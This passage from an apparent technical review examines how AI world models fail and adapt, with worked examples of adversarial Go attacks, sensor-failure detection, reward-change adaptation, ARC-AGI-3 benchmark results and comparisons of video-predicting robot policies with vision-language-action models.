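The defences made attacks harder. After nine rounds, the program could beat all the earlier attackers, and one new attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. But the attacker in the second row needed only 26% of the defender's computing power. It used another version of the ring trick, with a smaller group of stones inside the ring. People find all the versions about equally easy to handle, so the programs had apparently learned to recognise particular shapes without learning what makes a ring vulnerable.

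The vision transformer result suggests that the convolutional network wasn't the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program practises only against itself. An opponent with the same blind spot never exploits it, so the program gets little practice with these positions. The thin-coverage explanation of brittleness would then apply even to a system that can generate unlimited data and simulate every move correctly.

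Go is an extreme case because an opponent deliberately searches for KataGo's weaknesses, and most robots don't face such an opponent. But a planner's own search can find similar weaknesses when it looks for actions with high predicted scores. In Hamrick and colleagues' maze experiment, a milder case with no opponent, even a perfect simulator couldn't make up for MuZero's unreliable value function. A robustness test therefore needs to check how a planner scores unfamiliar states as well as how it predicts them.

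## Noticing that the world has changed, and adapting

Most remedies for a faulty world model keep the agent away from its errors. An agent can also correct the errors, because at every step it can compare what the model predicted with what happened. The full process has five steps:

1. Predict the next observation before acting.
2. Compare it with the real one, and raise an alarm if the gap is unusually large.
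3. Find out which part of the model is wrong, or whether a sensor has failed.
4. Correct that part and leave the rest alone.
5. Plan again.

When the courier's push at the barrier fails, it has to tell a closed road from a frozen camera or a slipping wheel. It can rule out a frozen camera by turning on the spot and checking that the picture changes. To rule out a slip, it can push again. Suppose the wheels slip on 10% of pushes, and one street in a hundred is closed on any given day (the figures are invented):

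| Failed pushes in a row | Chance that the road is closed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 91% |

A courier that changed its map after one failure would usually be wrong. Waiting for the third failure only lengthens the first delivery from 27 steps to 29. The courier should then mark one street as closed, keep the rest of its map, and plan again from where it stands.

### Changes that raise no alarm

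This process starts only if the agent runs into the change. Sutton's agents ran into the blocked path, but when he opened a shortcut, the old path still worked, so only the agent with a bonus for trying actions it had long neglected found the shortcut.

That bonus grew with the square root of the time since the agent last tried an action. For the courier, checking the barrier adds 13 steps to a 14-step delivery if the road is still closed. If the bonus is 1.3 steps times the square root of the days since the last check, it reaches 13 steps after 100 days, and the courier goes back. If the road has reopened, the courier saves 4 steps on that delivery and every later one. A larger bonus would find reopened roads sooner but waste more trips on closed ones, so the best size depends on how often roads change.

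### Using surprise to reject bad sensor data

DreamerV3 already contains what it needs to measure surprise, because its training uses the gap between its predictor *p* and its encoder *q*. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, measure the same gap while the agent is acting:

surprise = KL[*q*(*z* | *h*, *x*) ‖ *p*(*z* | *h*)]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero if the observation adds nothing to what the agent had predicted. When Zollicoffer and colleagues added noise to the sensors of simulated cars and robots, surprise rose with the noise's intensity.

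Their agent uses this to choose which sensors to trust. It looks for the set that produces the least surprise and acts on those sensors alone. Each added sensor doubles the time it takes to test every possible set, so they also developed a much faster search, which worked about as well. The agent loses sensors at random during training, because otherwise a missing sensor would itself be surprising.

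*World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) tested an agent that chooses between its sensors. The tests used the driving simulator CARLA, with up to five sensors failing and at least one always working. The failures included random pixel noise, glare that whitened the whole image, unstable brightness, and lag, in which the sensor repeats old frames. As more sensors failed, ordinary DreamerV3 often scored near or below zero, while the agent that chose its sensors generally scored highest. It also did better than an agent that had trained with random sensor loss but couldn't choose between sensors, so the choice itself seems to help. In the paper's appendices, however, its scores fell steadily as lag increased and dropped sharply under strong pixel noise.

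Zollicoffer and colleagues designed a method for agents that have only one camera and so can't switch to another sensor. The agent reconstructs each image without using its memory. If the error is more than five standard deviations from normal, the agent tries to remove the noise and checks again. If that fails, it ignores the camera and relies on the world model's predictions, which gradually become less accurate. Once it accepts an image again, it resets its memory to match that image. This method scored highest under every type of noise in a test of four-lane driving.

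They also applied the method to Cosmos-Predict 2.5, Nvidia's video world model, with 75% of the input corrupted. A score for the quality of the generated video rose from 0.755 to 0.810. The gains were largest for unstable brightness (0.719 to 0.812) and glare (0.726 to 0.809). But better video doesn't necessarily mean a robot would do its task better.

The method's main weakness is that it treats surprise as a sign of bad data, but a changed world is surprising too. Suppose the courier's camera shows a new barrier but its low-resolution laser scanner misses it. The scanner's readings match the old map, so the method would minimize surprise by switching off the camera. The single-camera test partly avoids this problem because it ignores memory, so an ordinary picture of an unexpected street would pass. But a frozen camera would pass for the same reason, and a clear picture of an unfamiliar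 object might fail.

### When surprise misleads

An observation can be unexpected without being important. If someone repaints every house on the route, the courier's predictions will be wrong all day, but its best route won't change. Prediction error was also a poor guide to planning success in the tests of planners, so an agent should check whether correcting an error would change its plan before putting much effort into it.

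Some things are also impossible to predict. Suppose the prediction error is usually about 10 beside a fountain, because the spray is random, and 0.5 on a quiet street. One day the error on the street is 3. An alarm set at 5 would go off at the fountain every day and miss the change on the street. Comparing each error with its usual size works better, since 3 is six times the normal error for the street and 10 is ordinary for the fountain. A related problem is that an agent that explores by seeking out surprise may never stop watching the fountain. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

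The absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the model is right. The model can make confident but wrong predictions about a street the courier never visits. If the encoder has learned to ignore barriers, the predicted and observed codes may match even when a barrier fills the image. A policy training in imagination gets no warning, because there are no real observations to compare with the model's predictions.

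### One changed reward

Even an agent that has noticed a change may fail to use what it has learned. *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) introduces a test of this called local change adaptation, or LoCA. In a courier version of the test, a delivery to the north office earns 4 points and one to the south office earns 2, so the courier learns to head north from almost everywhere. The reward for a north delivery then drops to 1 point. For a while, the courier can move only within the streets next to the north office, where it can learn about the drop. The test is whether it heads south when it is later placed elsewhere in town.

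The courier hasn't travelled south since the change, so it must combine the new payment with its old knowledge of the streets. A model-free agent generally needs more practice across the whole town, while an agent with an accurate model and a good planner should need no extra practice.

Van Seijen and colleagues measured how much further training each agent needed. An agent that fails every test for 1,000 steps and always succeeds afterwards scores 1,000, and the ideal score is zero. On a simple task in which an underpowered car must climb a hill, the model-free algorithm Sarsa scored 7,300. MuZero, which plans with a learned model, scored 2,240 with its best settings, so its model helped but left it far from the ideal. PlaNet, an older planning agent, couldn't learn the car task in the first place. In a grid world, a small agent that stored its model in a table and planned thoroughly scored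 zero, even when it learned ten times more slowly than usual.

One possible reason for MuZero's result comes from another experiment in the grid world. Van Seijen and colleagues compared models that predict different numbers of steps ahead (figures in thousands of steps lost, so lower is better):

| Model predicts | Learning the task from scratch | Adapting to the changed reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step ahead | 43.0 | 1.7 |
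| 2 steps ahead | 40.3 | 24.9 |
| 5 steps ahead | 34.5 | 34.8 |

The agents that looked further ahead learned a new task faster but adapted far more slowly when the world changed. Their world models receive only the current state and the next action, so a five-step prediction depends on an assumption about the other four actions, which the model learns from the agent's old behaviour. If the courier has always gone north, the model predicts that the courier will end up further north whichever way it turns first. A designer who chose a model by how fast the agent learned one task would therefore pick the one that adapts most slowly.

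In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) simplified the test so that an agent passes if it eventually behaves almost optimally everywhere after seeing only the changed area. They tested PlaNet and DreamerV2 on a simulated arm with two targets. Both learned the original task but failed after it changed.

An agent with a partly corrected model can do worse than one with no model. Wan and colleagues tested three simple model-based agents in a grid world, and after the change two of them earned less reward than Sarsa, which has no model. Sarsa kept going to the old target and collected its reduced reward, while the two model-based agents mostly moved back and forth between the targets and earned nothing.

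### Why old experience gets in the way

DreamerV2 and PlaNet fail largely because of the replay buffer, the store of past experience from which their world models learn. Suppose the courier's buffer holds 900 northern deliveries at the old payment of 4 and 100 at the new payment of 1. A model that minimises its squared error over all 1,000 will predict a payment of 3.7, so north still looks better than south.

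Emptying the buffer causes the opposite problem. When Wan and colleagues emptied it as the change happened, DreamerV2 learned the correct reward for the changed target, but its predictions elsewhere became badly wrong. A neural network uses the same weights for many situations, so training on one can overwrite what it learned about others, which is called catastrophic forgetting.

*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) solved both problems with a small change to the buffer. When an ordinary buffer is full, it deletes its oldest experience, whereas this one deletes the oldest experience from the same neighbourhood as the new one. New northern deliveries therefore replace old northern ones, and the southern deliveries stay in the buffer. A separate network determines neighbourhoods by learning codes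 in which states one action apart are close together.

With this buffer, DreamerV2 and PlaNet both came close to the best possible score after the change. The true reward at the changed target was now 1, but DreamerV2 predicted about 2.5 with a large ordinary buffer. It predicted about 1 with the new buffer. It also predicted about 1 with a small ordinary buffer, but forgot the reward at the other target. The new buffer was also smaller, holding about 30,000 experiences on the car task, compared with 4.5 million in the best ordinary buffer.

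The fix doesn't yet cover the courier's closed road, because Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues changed only rewards. When a street closes, the squares on either side of the barrier become many steps apart, so the learned neighbourhoods are out of date too. They note that the network would then have to keep learning. Their tasks were also easy to explore, and the arm typically needed only about 25 actions to reach a target.

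Other methods address the problem. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives agents such as Dreamer separate models for different parts of the environment, so that correcting one needn't damage the others. *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation* (2023) keeps a single model but trains it more often on experiences that are new or that it predicts badly.

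### Models made of rules

A model made of explicit rules is easier to correct locally. If one rule is that pushing north from the sixth square leads to the seventh, the courier can replace that rule without changing any other. *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (Balloch, 2023) describes WorldCloner, which learns rules of this kind from experience. When an observation contradicts a rule, the agent detects that the world has changed and can rewrite the rule from that one observation. The corrected model then generates imagined practice for a neural policy, which recovers in fewer real steps than purely neural methods.

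Balloch's system was built for sudden, lasting changes. When wheels can slip, learning from one observation is risky, because a single slip could make the courier's map show an open road as closed. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) also concludes that symbolic models are good at separating what must change from what can stay, but that rules for complex continuous motion can be difficult to learn without prior knowledge. For example, the way a wet cup slides through a gripper is harder to express as a rule than a street closure.

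### Learning an unfamiliar world

A harder test is to put an agent in a world whose rules it has never seen. *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (2025) proposes using newly invented games, because an agent can't rely on past practice with them. The games should have new structures, make intuitive sense to people, and vary in how their worlds work and how a player can learn about those worlds.

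*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) follows these criteria in AutumnBench, a set of 43 small grid worlds. In its test procedure, WorldTest, the agent first explores a world with no time limit, goal or reward. It then faces one of three kinds of task: filling in a hidden part of an image, planning a route to a given arrangement, or spotting when one of the world's rules changes. In the rule-change task, the agent gets full marks for naming the exact step, partial marks for a late answer and none for a false alarm.

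People outperformed all five AI models in every world and on every kind of task. The gap is somewhat inflated because the human score for each problem was the 80th percentile of 20 attempts, while each model had one attempt. The models, which included o3 and Claude 4 Sonnet, date from 2025.

People spent about 12.5% of their distinct actions on resetting the world and another 12.5% on waiting to see what would happen. No model spent more than 7% on the two combined, and Claude never reset 31 of the 43 worlds. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done, which is a good way to test a guess about a rule. The models also often recognised that an observation contradicted a rule they had learned, but still used the old rule to answer.

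### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, shows how quickly this has changed. The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presents the games as a test of whether a system can explore, form a model, infer the goal and plan. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring, which compares the number of actions with that of the second-best of ten first-time human players:

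score for a level = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

An AI that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 therefore scores 1%. At the launch in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1% overall. The main results since then, in percent:

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard set-up | With saved reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March | 0.4 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8 | – |
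| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2 | – |

The December scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. In the standard set-up, a model keeps only the notes it writes. In the other set-up, it also keeps its earlier reasoning from move to move, with a summary when the record gets too long.

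Several of the best systems build models of the games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra turned unfamiliar games into "compact symbolic world models", writing the mechanics as logical rules and inventing a shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Claude Opus 5 translated games into algebra and worked out its own equations for reflections.

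These written rules are explicit in that anyone can read them, but the language model still has to work out what they imply. In Schema, a system described in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model instead writes each game's rules as a program, checks the program against everything that has happened so far, and plans by running it. If a prediction fails, the language model revises the program. This is almost exactly the five-step process described for the courier.

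GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with Schema and 13.33% without it. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, used together with Schema, scored about 99%. Both Schema results are slightly inflated because Zeng and colleagues reran games that scored below 80 with a stronger model or setting and kept the better score. They also had access to the public games while building the system, which can greatly affect scores. The Decoder reports that an earlier hand-made set-up for Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game it was built for and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

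It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from having an explicit world model. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when it could keep its reasoning between moves and summarise long histories, without a separate program that represented the rules. An agent that forgets what it has tried can't correct its world model, so some of Schema's advantage may come from its record of past moves. Separating the effect of memory from that of an explicit world model would require testing the same language model with the same memory, with and without a program it can run.

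Prior knowledge may also explain part of the progress. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports Opus 5's results on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move, so it can't have learned them by experimenting. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than the older Opus 4.8. Opus 5 may therefore have learned a lot about this type of puzzle in training, which is useful but different from adapting to a new world.

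An agent in ARC-AGI-3 also knows from the start that it has to learn the rules. The courier's problem is harder in one respect, because the courier must notice when a map that has always worked stops working. The change-detection task in AutumnBench is closer to the courier's problem, but Warrier and colleagues tested it only on models that are now more than a year old.

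## Robot policies that predict video, compared with those that do not

World-action models (WAMs) learn from video how things move, which is hard to capture in written rules. Researchers now test them on the same robot benchmarks as vision-language-action models (VLAs), but the published comparisons conflict on whether predicting the future makes a robot less brittle.

### From noise to frames and actions

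A typical WAM gradually turns random noise into a short clip of future frames and an action chunk, which is a list of the next motor commands. *OpenWAM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces one called OpenWAM-α. It joins a 5-billion-parameter video generator to a 1-billion-parameter action network, and the two exchange information at every layer.

In training, the policy receives recorded clips and actions mixed with noise:

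*x* = *t* × data + (1 − *t*) × noise

At *t* = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at *t* = 1 it is the recording. The network learns to predict the recording minus the noise, which is the direction from the noise to the recording. The loss is the sum of the squared errors for the frames and the actions.

When the robot runs, the policy starts with noise for both the video frames and the motor commands, and refines them together in ten steps. As an invented example, suppose the right command for one motor is 0.8 and its noise starts at −0.4. The difference is 1.2, so ten equal steps of 0.12 would reach 0.8. The policy isn't given the right command, so at each step it estimates the change from the camera image, the instruction, the arm's position and the half-finished frames. If those frames begin to show the gripper closing on a cup, the command can shift towards closing the gripper. The policy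 produces one sequence of actions without comparing it with others, so it isn't planning in the sense of the earlier experiments.

WAMs differ in how they use the predicted frames. Mai, Zhu and Do (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, distinguish three kinds:

- Joint WAMs, such as Cosmos-Policy and OpenWAM-α, generate frames and actions together.
- Sequential WAMs, such as LingBot-VA, generate the frames first and then infer the actions from them.
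- Auxiliary WAMs, such as Fast-WAM (also written FastWAM), learn to predict frames in training but skip them when the robot runs.

Fast-WAM's video network processes the current camera image once and stores the resulting features. The action network reads these features at each of its denoising steps, which saves a lot of time. In *Faster-WAM*, Ma, Xue and colleagues (2026) measured about 4.8 seconds per action chunk for LingBot-VA, 0.2 seconds for Fast-WAM and 0.07 seconds for the VLA π0.5 on a consumer graphics card.

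Skipping the frames may reduce accuracy only slightly, because the benefit doesn't seem to come from finished frames. In controlled tests on RoboTwin 2.0, the benchmark for two-armed robots, Wang and colleagues got a success rate of 92.4% when the action network had access to the video network's features and 87.4% when the two networks were isolated. But generating the frames before the actions never did better than generating both at once. In a similar test on altered tasks in *ΔWAM*, using four passes through the video network instead of one raised success only from 87.8% to 88.1%. This fits the results for Just Action Models, which became more robust by learning to predict, without generating any frames.

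### Results on altered tasks

The March 2026 study *Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?* found that WAMs were generally more robust. Cosmos-Policy succeeded in 82.2% of trials on LIBERO-Plus, which makes seven kinds of change to the LIBERO tasks. LingBot-VA succeeded in 74.2% on RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, which makes the same kinds of change to two-armed tasks. According to the study, VLAs such as π0.5 can be equally robust on certain tasks but typically need extensive training on varied robot data.

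On LIBERO-Plus, though, π0.5 has the higher score of the two, at 85.7% in the table in *ΔWAM*. On RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, WAMs do have a clear lead, but most of it was there before anything changed. LingBot-VA's 74.2% also counts the unaltered tasks. Averaging only the seven altered sets gives a different picture:

| Policy | Family | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Share of success kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
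| π0.5 | VLA | 78.4% | 55.8% | 71% |
| X-VLA | VLA | 65.6% | 51.3% | 78% |
| LingBot-VA | WAM | 92.1% | 71.6% | 78% |
| Motus | WAM | 87.0% | 69.2% | 80% |
| Fast-WAM | WAM | 91.2% | 72.7% | 80% |

LingBot-VA led π0.5 by 14 points on the original tasks and by 16 on the altered ones. X-VLA kept the same share of its success on the altered tasks as LingBot-VA did. These WAMs are better at two-armed tasks, which matters when choosing a policy, but their lead is weak evidence that they are less brittle.

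In September, Wang and colleagues reported almost the opposite pattern, with WAMs doing better in familiar conditions and VLAs in unfamiliar ones. Their cleanest comparison is between Fast-WAM and StarVLA, an open-source VLA, because neither had robot pretraining. Fast-WAM did better on the original LIBERO tasks but scored 51.5% on LIBERO-Plus, compared with 74.1% for StarVLA. OpenWAM-α, which was pretrained on about 6,400 hours of human and robot recordings, was close to the top on most other benchmarks but scored only 69.2% on LIBERO-Plus.

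### Why some WAMs did badly

Wang and colleagues suggest three reasons for these results: too little relevant training data, prediction of pixels rather than meaning, and errors that build up over a long predicted clip. They inferred these reasons mostly by comparing finished systems that differ in many ways, so the reasons are much less certain than the scores. Results from other WAMs help to test them. Success rates in percent on LIBERO-Plus:

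| Policy | Camera moved | New starting pose | New background | Noisy image | All seven changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarVLA | 52.5 | 49.8 | 95.7 | 73.0 | 74.1 |
| Fast-WAM | 16.4 | 44.5 | 53.7 | 37.7 | 51.5 |
| OpenWAM-α | 33.8 | 76.1 | 87.1 | 39.8 | 69.2 |
| Faster-WAM | 76.5 | 58.3 | 60.7 | 84.6 | 78.3 |
| ΔWAM | 60.9 | 96.2 | 94.1 | 96.4 | 87.8 |

The data explanation has the best support. In a controlled experiment on RoboTwin, Wang and colleagues pretrained WAMs on 600 hours of recordings, then fine-tuned them on tidy scenes only. Pretraining helped a little in tidy scenes and much more in randomised ones. Versions also trained on first-person video of people working did best in the randomised scenes. OpenWAM-α's own pretraining included relatively little single-arm data, and the real recordings in that data came from fixed camera positions. That could explain why it performed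 so badly when cameras were moved on LIBERO-Plus, which uses a one-armed robot.

The second explanation is that training a network to predict pixels, or a VAE's compressed version of them, makes it sensitive to camera position and noise. Wang and colleagues call this an inherent limitation that only large-scale pretraining can make up for. They note that Being-H0.7, a WAM that uses the semantic features of V-JEPA 2.1, is much less sensitive to both.

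Faster-WAM is strong evidence against this. Like Fast-WAM, it learns to predict future frames and has no robot pretraining, and it uses the same video generator. The two score about the same on the original LIBERO tasks (98.3% and 97.6%), but Faster-WAM scores 27 points higher on the altered ones. Ma and colleagues mainly changed the action network. They cut it to a single layer that takes as input a learned mixture of all the video network's layers. They also stopped giving it the instruction and the arm's position directly, so this information has to come through the video network.

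Cutting the action network to one layer made the policy more robust, and removing the direct inputs made it much more robust still. Ma and colleagues think a large action network overfits to the limited number of demonstrations. Causal confusion over the arm's position may also contribute. Fast-WAM's weakness therefore seems to come largely from how it turns video features into actions.

*ΔWAM* also keeps a VAE target, but its policy predicts only how the scene will differ from the current frame. A separate world model predicts what would happen under eight slight variations of each recorded action. Training gives extra weight to errors in the parts of the future that respond to these variations. This weighting raised success on LIBERO-Plus from 79.0% to 87.8%. The policy does very well on noisy images, so predicting VAE codes doesn't necessarily make a policy sensitive to noise. It remains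 weak when the camera moves.

Wang and colleagues tested semantic targets and found that compressed DINOv3 features worked nearly as well as the VAE's codes. But they tested only in conditions like those in training, so they did not measure robustness.

Wang and colleagues' third explanation, accumulating errors, doesn't fit their main example. Fast-WAM generates no future frames when it runs, so it has no chain of predictions in which errors could accumulate. Training it to predict long clips might still harm its features, but they didn't test this by varying the clip length.

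The result also depends on the baseline. StarVLA beats Fast-WAM by 23 points on LIBERO-Plus, but ImageWAM, another WAM without robot pretraining, beats the VLA π0 by 30. Scores for a single model can vary almost as much. *ΔWAM* lists π0 at 53.6% and a rerun of π0 at 69.4%. In the rerun, success under moved cameras rose from 13.8% to 61.0%. ImageWAM scores 83.1% in Wang and colleagues' table, but Yu and colleagues' version, trained to generate images, reached about 65% on a subset of the same benchmark. A gap of 15 or 20 points between two policies from different papers may therefore reflect differences in training or testing.

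### The best scores from each family

The highest LIBERO-Plus scores in these papers are close:

| Family | Policy | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| VLA | Qwen-RobotManip | 89.0% |
| VLA | ACoT-VLA | 86.6% |
| WAM | ΔWAM | 87.8% |
| WAM | ABot-M0.5 | 83.4% |

ΔWAM's total may be too high, because its scores for the seven kinds of change average only 83.4%. The two numbers can differ, since the total pools all trials and some kinds of change have more trials than others. But for every other policy in the same table, the total is within three points of the average and almost always below it. If ΔWAM's true total is nearer 83%, the best VLAs are a few points ahead of it.

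ImageWAM, ΔWAM and Faster-WAM each succeed on about 91% of tasks with reworded instructions, more than any VLA in these tables. This fits poorly with Kadam and Parsa's view that WAMs tend to be weaker on language. But it isn't strong evidence that these WAMs understand instructions, because Fei and colleagues found that a policy can pass that test while ignoring the instruction.

*RoboSeed* evaluates policies from both families but gives no overall ranking, because the test protocols differ and some measurements are missing. It also seems right not to rank the two families, because the differences within each family are far larger than the difference between their best members.

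### Real robots

Tests on real robots show the same disagreement. Wang and colleagues and Ma and colleagues both compared their own WAM with π0.5 and LingBot-VA on arms made by Franka:

| Policy | Wang and colleagues, six tasks | Ma and colleagues, four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 (VLA) | 55.0% | 86.3% |
| LingBot-VA (WAM) | 77.5% | 52.5% |
| The team's own WAM | 82.5% | 81.3% |

LingBot-VA beat π0.5 by 22 points in one laboratory and lost to it by 34 in the other. Differences between the tasks probably explain some of this discrepancy. In Ma and colleagues' tests, LingBot-VA succeeded in at least 90% of trials on two pick-and-place tasks but in only 10% on pushing a T-shaped block and on a long task of arranging objects. It also took almost 11 seconds to compute each action chunk, which is a serious handicap when a robot has to correct itself often.

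OpenWAM-α did well on other robots too. On 18 two-armed tasks, it succeeded in 24.4% of trials, compared with 12.8% for π0.5. Wang and colleagues also tested both policies on a robot with dexterous hands that was not in OpenWAM-α's pretraining data. On two of the tasks, stacking a tower and collecting shuttlecocks, OpenWAM-α succeeded in 10 of 20 trials under familiar conditions, and π0.5 in 3 of 20. When the conditions changed, OpenWAM-α succeeded in 7 of 25 trials and π0.5 in 4 of 25.

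OpenWAM-α still did better after the change, which counts against the claim that VLAs generalise better. But its lead shrank, as we would expect if the claim were true, and the numbers are too small to settle the question.

*ΔWAM* reports a more direct case of robustness. In a task of moving ingredients, its policy and π0.5 made similar progress under standard conditions, averaging 0.63 and 0.73 out of 1. Under green light, and again with a new background, ΔWAM scored 0.60 and π0.5 scored 0.10. Fast-WAM had also learned to predict video, but it fell to 0.10 in both cases, so that training wasn't enough by itself. Each score is an average of only three trials.

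### How the robots move

Mai and colleagues recorded how seven policies moved and what else they disturbed, because a success rate doesn't show whether a robot knocked over a glass while reaching for a cup.

On the original LIBERO tasks, WAMs generally moved more smoothly than VLAs, with fewer sudden changes of direction or speed. But smoothness can be misleading. On RoboTwin 2.0, π0.5 looked smooth partly because it often barely moved. It succeeded in only 44.3% of trials and failed while hardly moving in another 53.0%.

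Mai and colleagues also examined the policies' internal features, using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into simpler parts. They classified each feature as memorised, reactive or predictive. A predictive feature carries information about future states or actions. The table gives results from the LIBERO tests:

| Policy | Generates the future when it runs? | Movement of the wrong objects (lower is better) | Predictive share of its features for the current image |
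|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Policy | Yes | 0.017 | 2.7% |
| LingBot-VA | Yes | 0.174 | 17.0% |
| VLA-JEPA | No | 0.036 | 13.2% |
| Fast-WAM | No | 0.673 | 4.0% |
| π0.5 | No | 0.687 | 1.2% |
| X-VLA | No | 0.736 | 0.3% |

Mai and colleagues take these results as support for predicting the future while the robot runs. Fast-WAM fits that view, since it skips its predictions at run time and disturbed other objects about as much as the VLAs did. But VLA-JEPA also skips its predictions at run time, and it disturbed very little. Predictive features don't explain the pattern either, because Cosmos-Policy has few of them and disturbed the least.

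LingBot-VA's results come only from LIBERO's long tasks, so they aren't fully comparable with the others. Mai and colleagues describe their evidence as associative rather than causal. They also didn't vary the test conditions, so cleaner movement doesn't necessarily mean a policy is less brittle.

### When something changes in mid-task

In most of these tests, the change is present from the start, but a robot at work may also have to cope with changes during a task, such as someone moving a cup as the robot reaches for it. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 8,000 pairs of trials. Both trials in a pair begin in the same state and follow the same actions until the gripper gets close to a particular object. One trial then continues as normal, while the other undergoes one of eight changes, such as the target moving, the camera shifting, the image becoming noisy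 or an obstacle appearing.

All fourteen policies they tested did worse after the change, by between 11.0 and 25.7 points. A selection of the results:

| Policy | Family | No change | Change in mid-task | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct2 | VLA | 80.3% | 66.9% | 13.4 |
| π0.5 | VLA | 79.7% | 65.7% | 13.9 |
| DM0.5 | VLA | 79.8% | 62.1% | 17.7 |
| Cosmos-Policy | WAM | 77.4% | 59.3% | 18.2 |
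| HiMem-WAM | WAM | 73.0% | 57.7% | 15.3 |
| DiT4DiT | WAM | 65.1% | 39.4% | 25.7 |
| X-VLA | VLA | 62.6% | 37.7% | 24.9 |
| Fast-WAM | WAM | 42.0% | 24.0% | 18.0 |
| SmolVLA | VLA | 26.1% | 15.0% | 11.0 |

Neither family was consistently better. VLAs had the three highest success rates after a change, and WAMs had the next two. One VLA and one WAM had the two largest losses. The policies also differ in size and training, so the test can't isolate the effect of predicting video.

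SmolVLA lost the fewest points, but it completed only about 2,090 of the 8,000 tasks without a change. With a change, it failed about 1,170 of those, or 56.1%. It also completed about 280 tasks that it had failed before, which reduced its net loss. MolmoAct2 lost more points but failed only 20.8% of the tasks it had completed before.

Moving the target lowered success rates more than any other change for eleven of the fourteen policies. Fast-WAM and DiT4DiT were instead most vulnerable to sudden noise in the image, which cut Fast-WAM's success rate from 43.4% to 0.3%. Fast-WAM also did poorly with noisy images on LIBERO-Plus. But this weakness isn't typical of WAMs, because HiMem-WAM lost fewer points to camera and sensor changes than any other policy.

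Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a shifted camera is harder to handle in mid-task or from the start:

| Policy | Original camera | Shifted from the start | Shifted in mid-task |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 68.2% | 1.3% | 12.4% |
| π0.5 | 79.5% | 51.3% | 55.3% |
| HiMem-WAM | 72.5% | 68.8% | 72.6% |

All three did slightly better when the camera shifted later, probably because the arm was already near its target. But in 84 cases, a policy succeeded with the camera shifted from the start and failed when it shifted mid-task. So some failures come from having to continue after an interruption, not just from the new view.

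Part of the problem could be that these policies carry out several actions between observations. After a change, Cosmos-Policy and Fast-WAM typically carried out seven more actions they had already chosen, and π0.5 carried out two. But more frequent observations didn't solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues varied the interval for four policies, and success with a change stayed at least 11 percentage points below success without one at every setting. X-VLA even did worse with more frequent observations, succeeding after a change 10.8% of the time when it observed every two actions and 39.2% when it observed every sixteen.

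Unlike an ordinary VLA, a WAM that generates future frames could compare those frames with what the camera shows and discard its remaining actions when the two no longer match. LIBERO-MAX would be a good test of this because its evaluator records exactly when each change happens. Zhang and colleagues suggest using it to evaluate future methods that cancel actions after a change.

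## World models inside language models

World-action models are built to predict video, but language models learn to predict the next word, so a world model inside one would be a by-product of that training. Some researchers attribute language models' mistakes to incoherent world models, while others have found surprisingly accurate world models inside them.

Researchers look for a hidden world model in two ways. They can search a network's internal activity for a description of the world's current state, then alter that description and see whether the output changes to match. Or they can look only at the network's answers and test whether they are consistent with a single world. Most of this work trains small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on sequences from a world with simple, exact rules.

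### A board that nobody showed the network

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT on 20 million random but legal games of Othello. Two players place discs on an 8-by-8 board and turn over any of the opponent's discs that they trap in a line. The network received only lists of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time. Memorisation can't explain this, because a version trained without one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of 0.02%.

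Li and colleagues then trained probes, small classifiers used to predict a fact from a network's internal activity. The best probes were wrong about whether a square was black, white or empty for only 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% when the network was untrained.

This shows that the network contains the information, but the network might not use it. To test whether it does, Li and colleagues altered the internal activity until the probe reported one disc as the opposite colour. The network's predicted moves changed to fit the new board, with an average of 0.12 wrong or missing moves, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game can reach.

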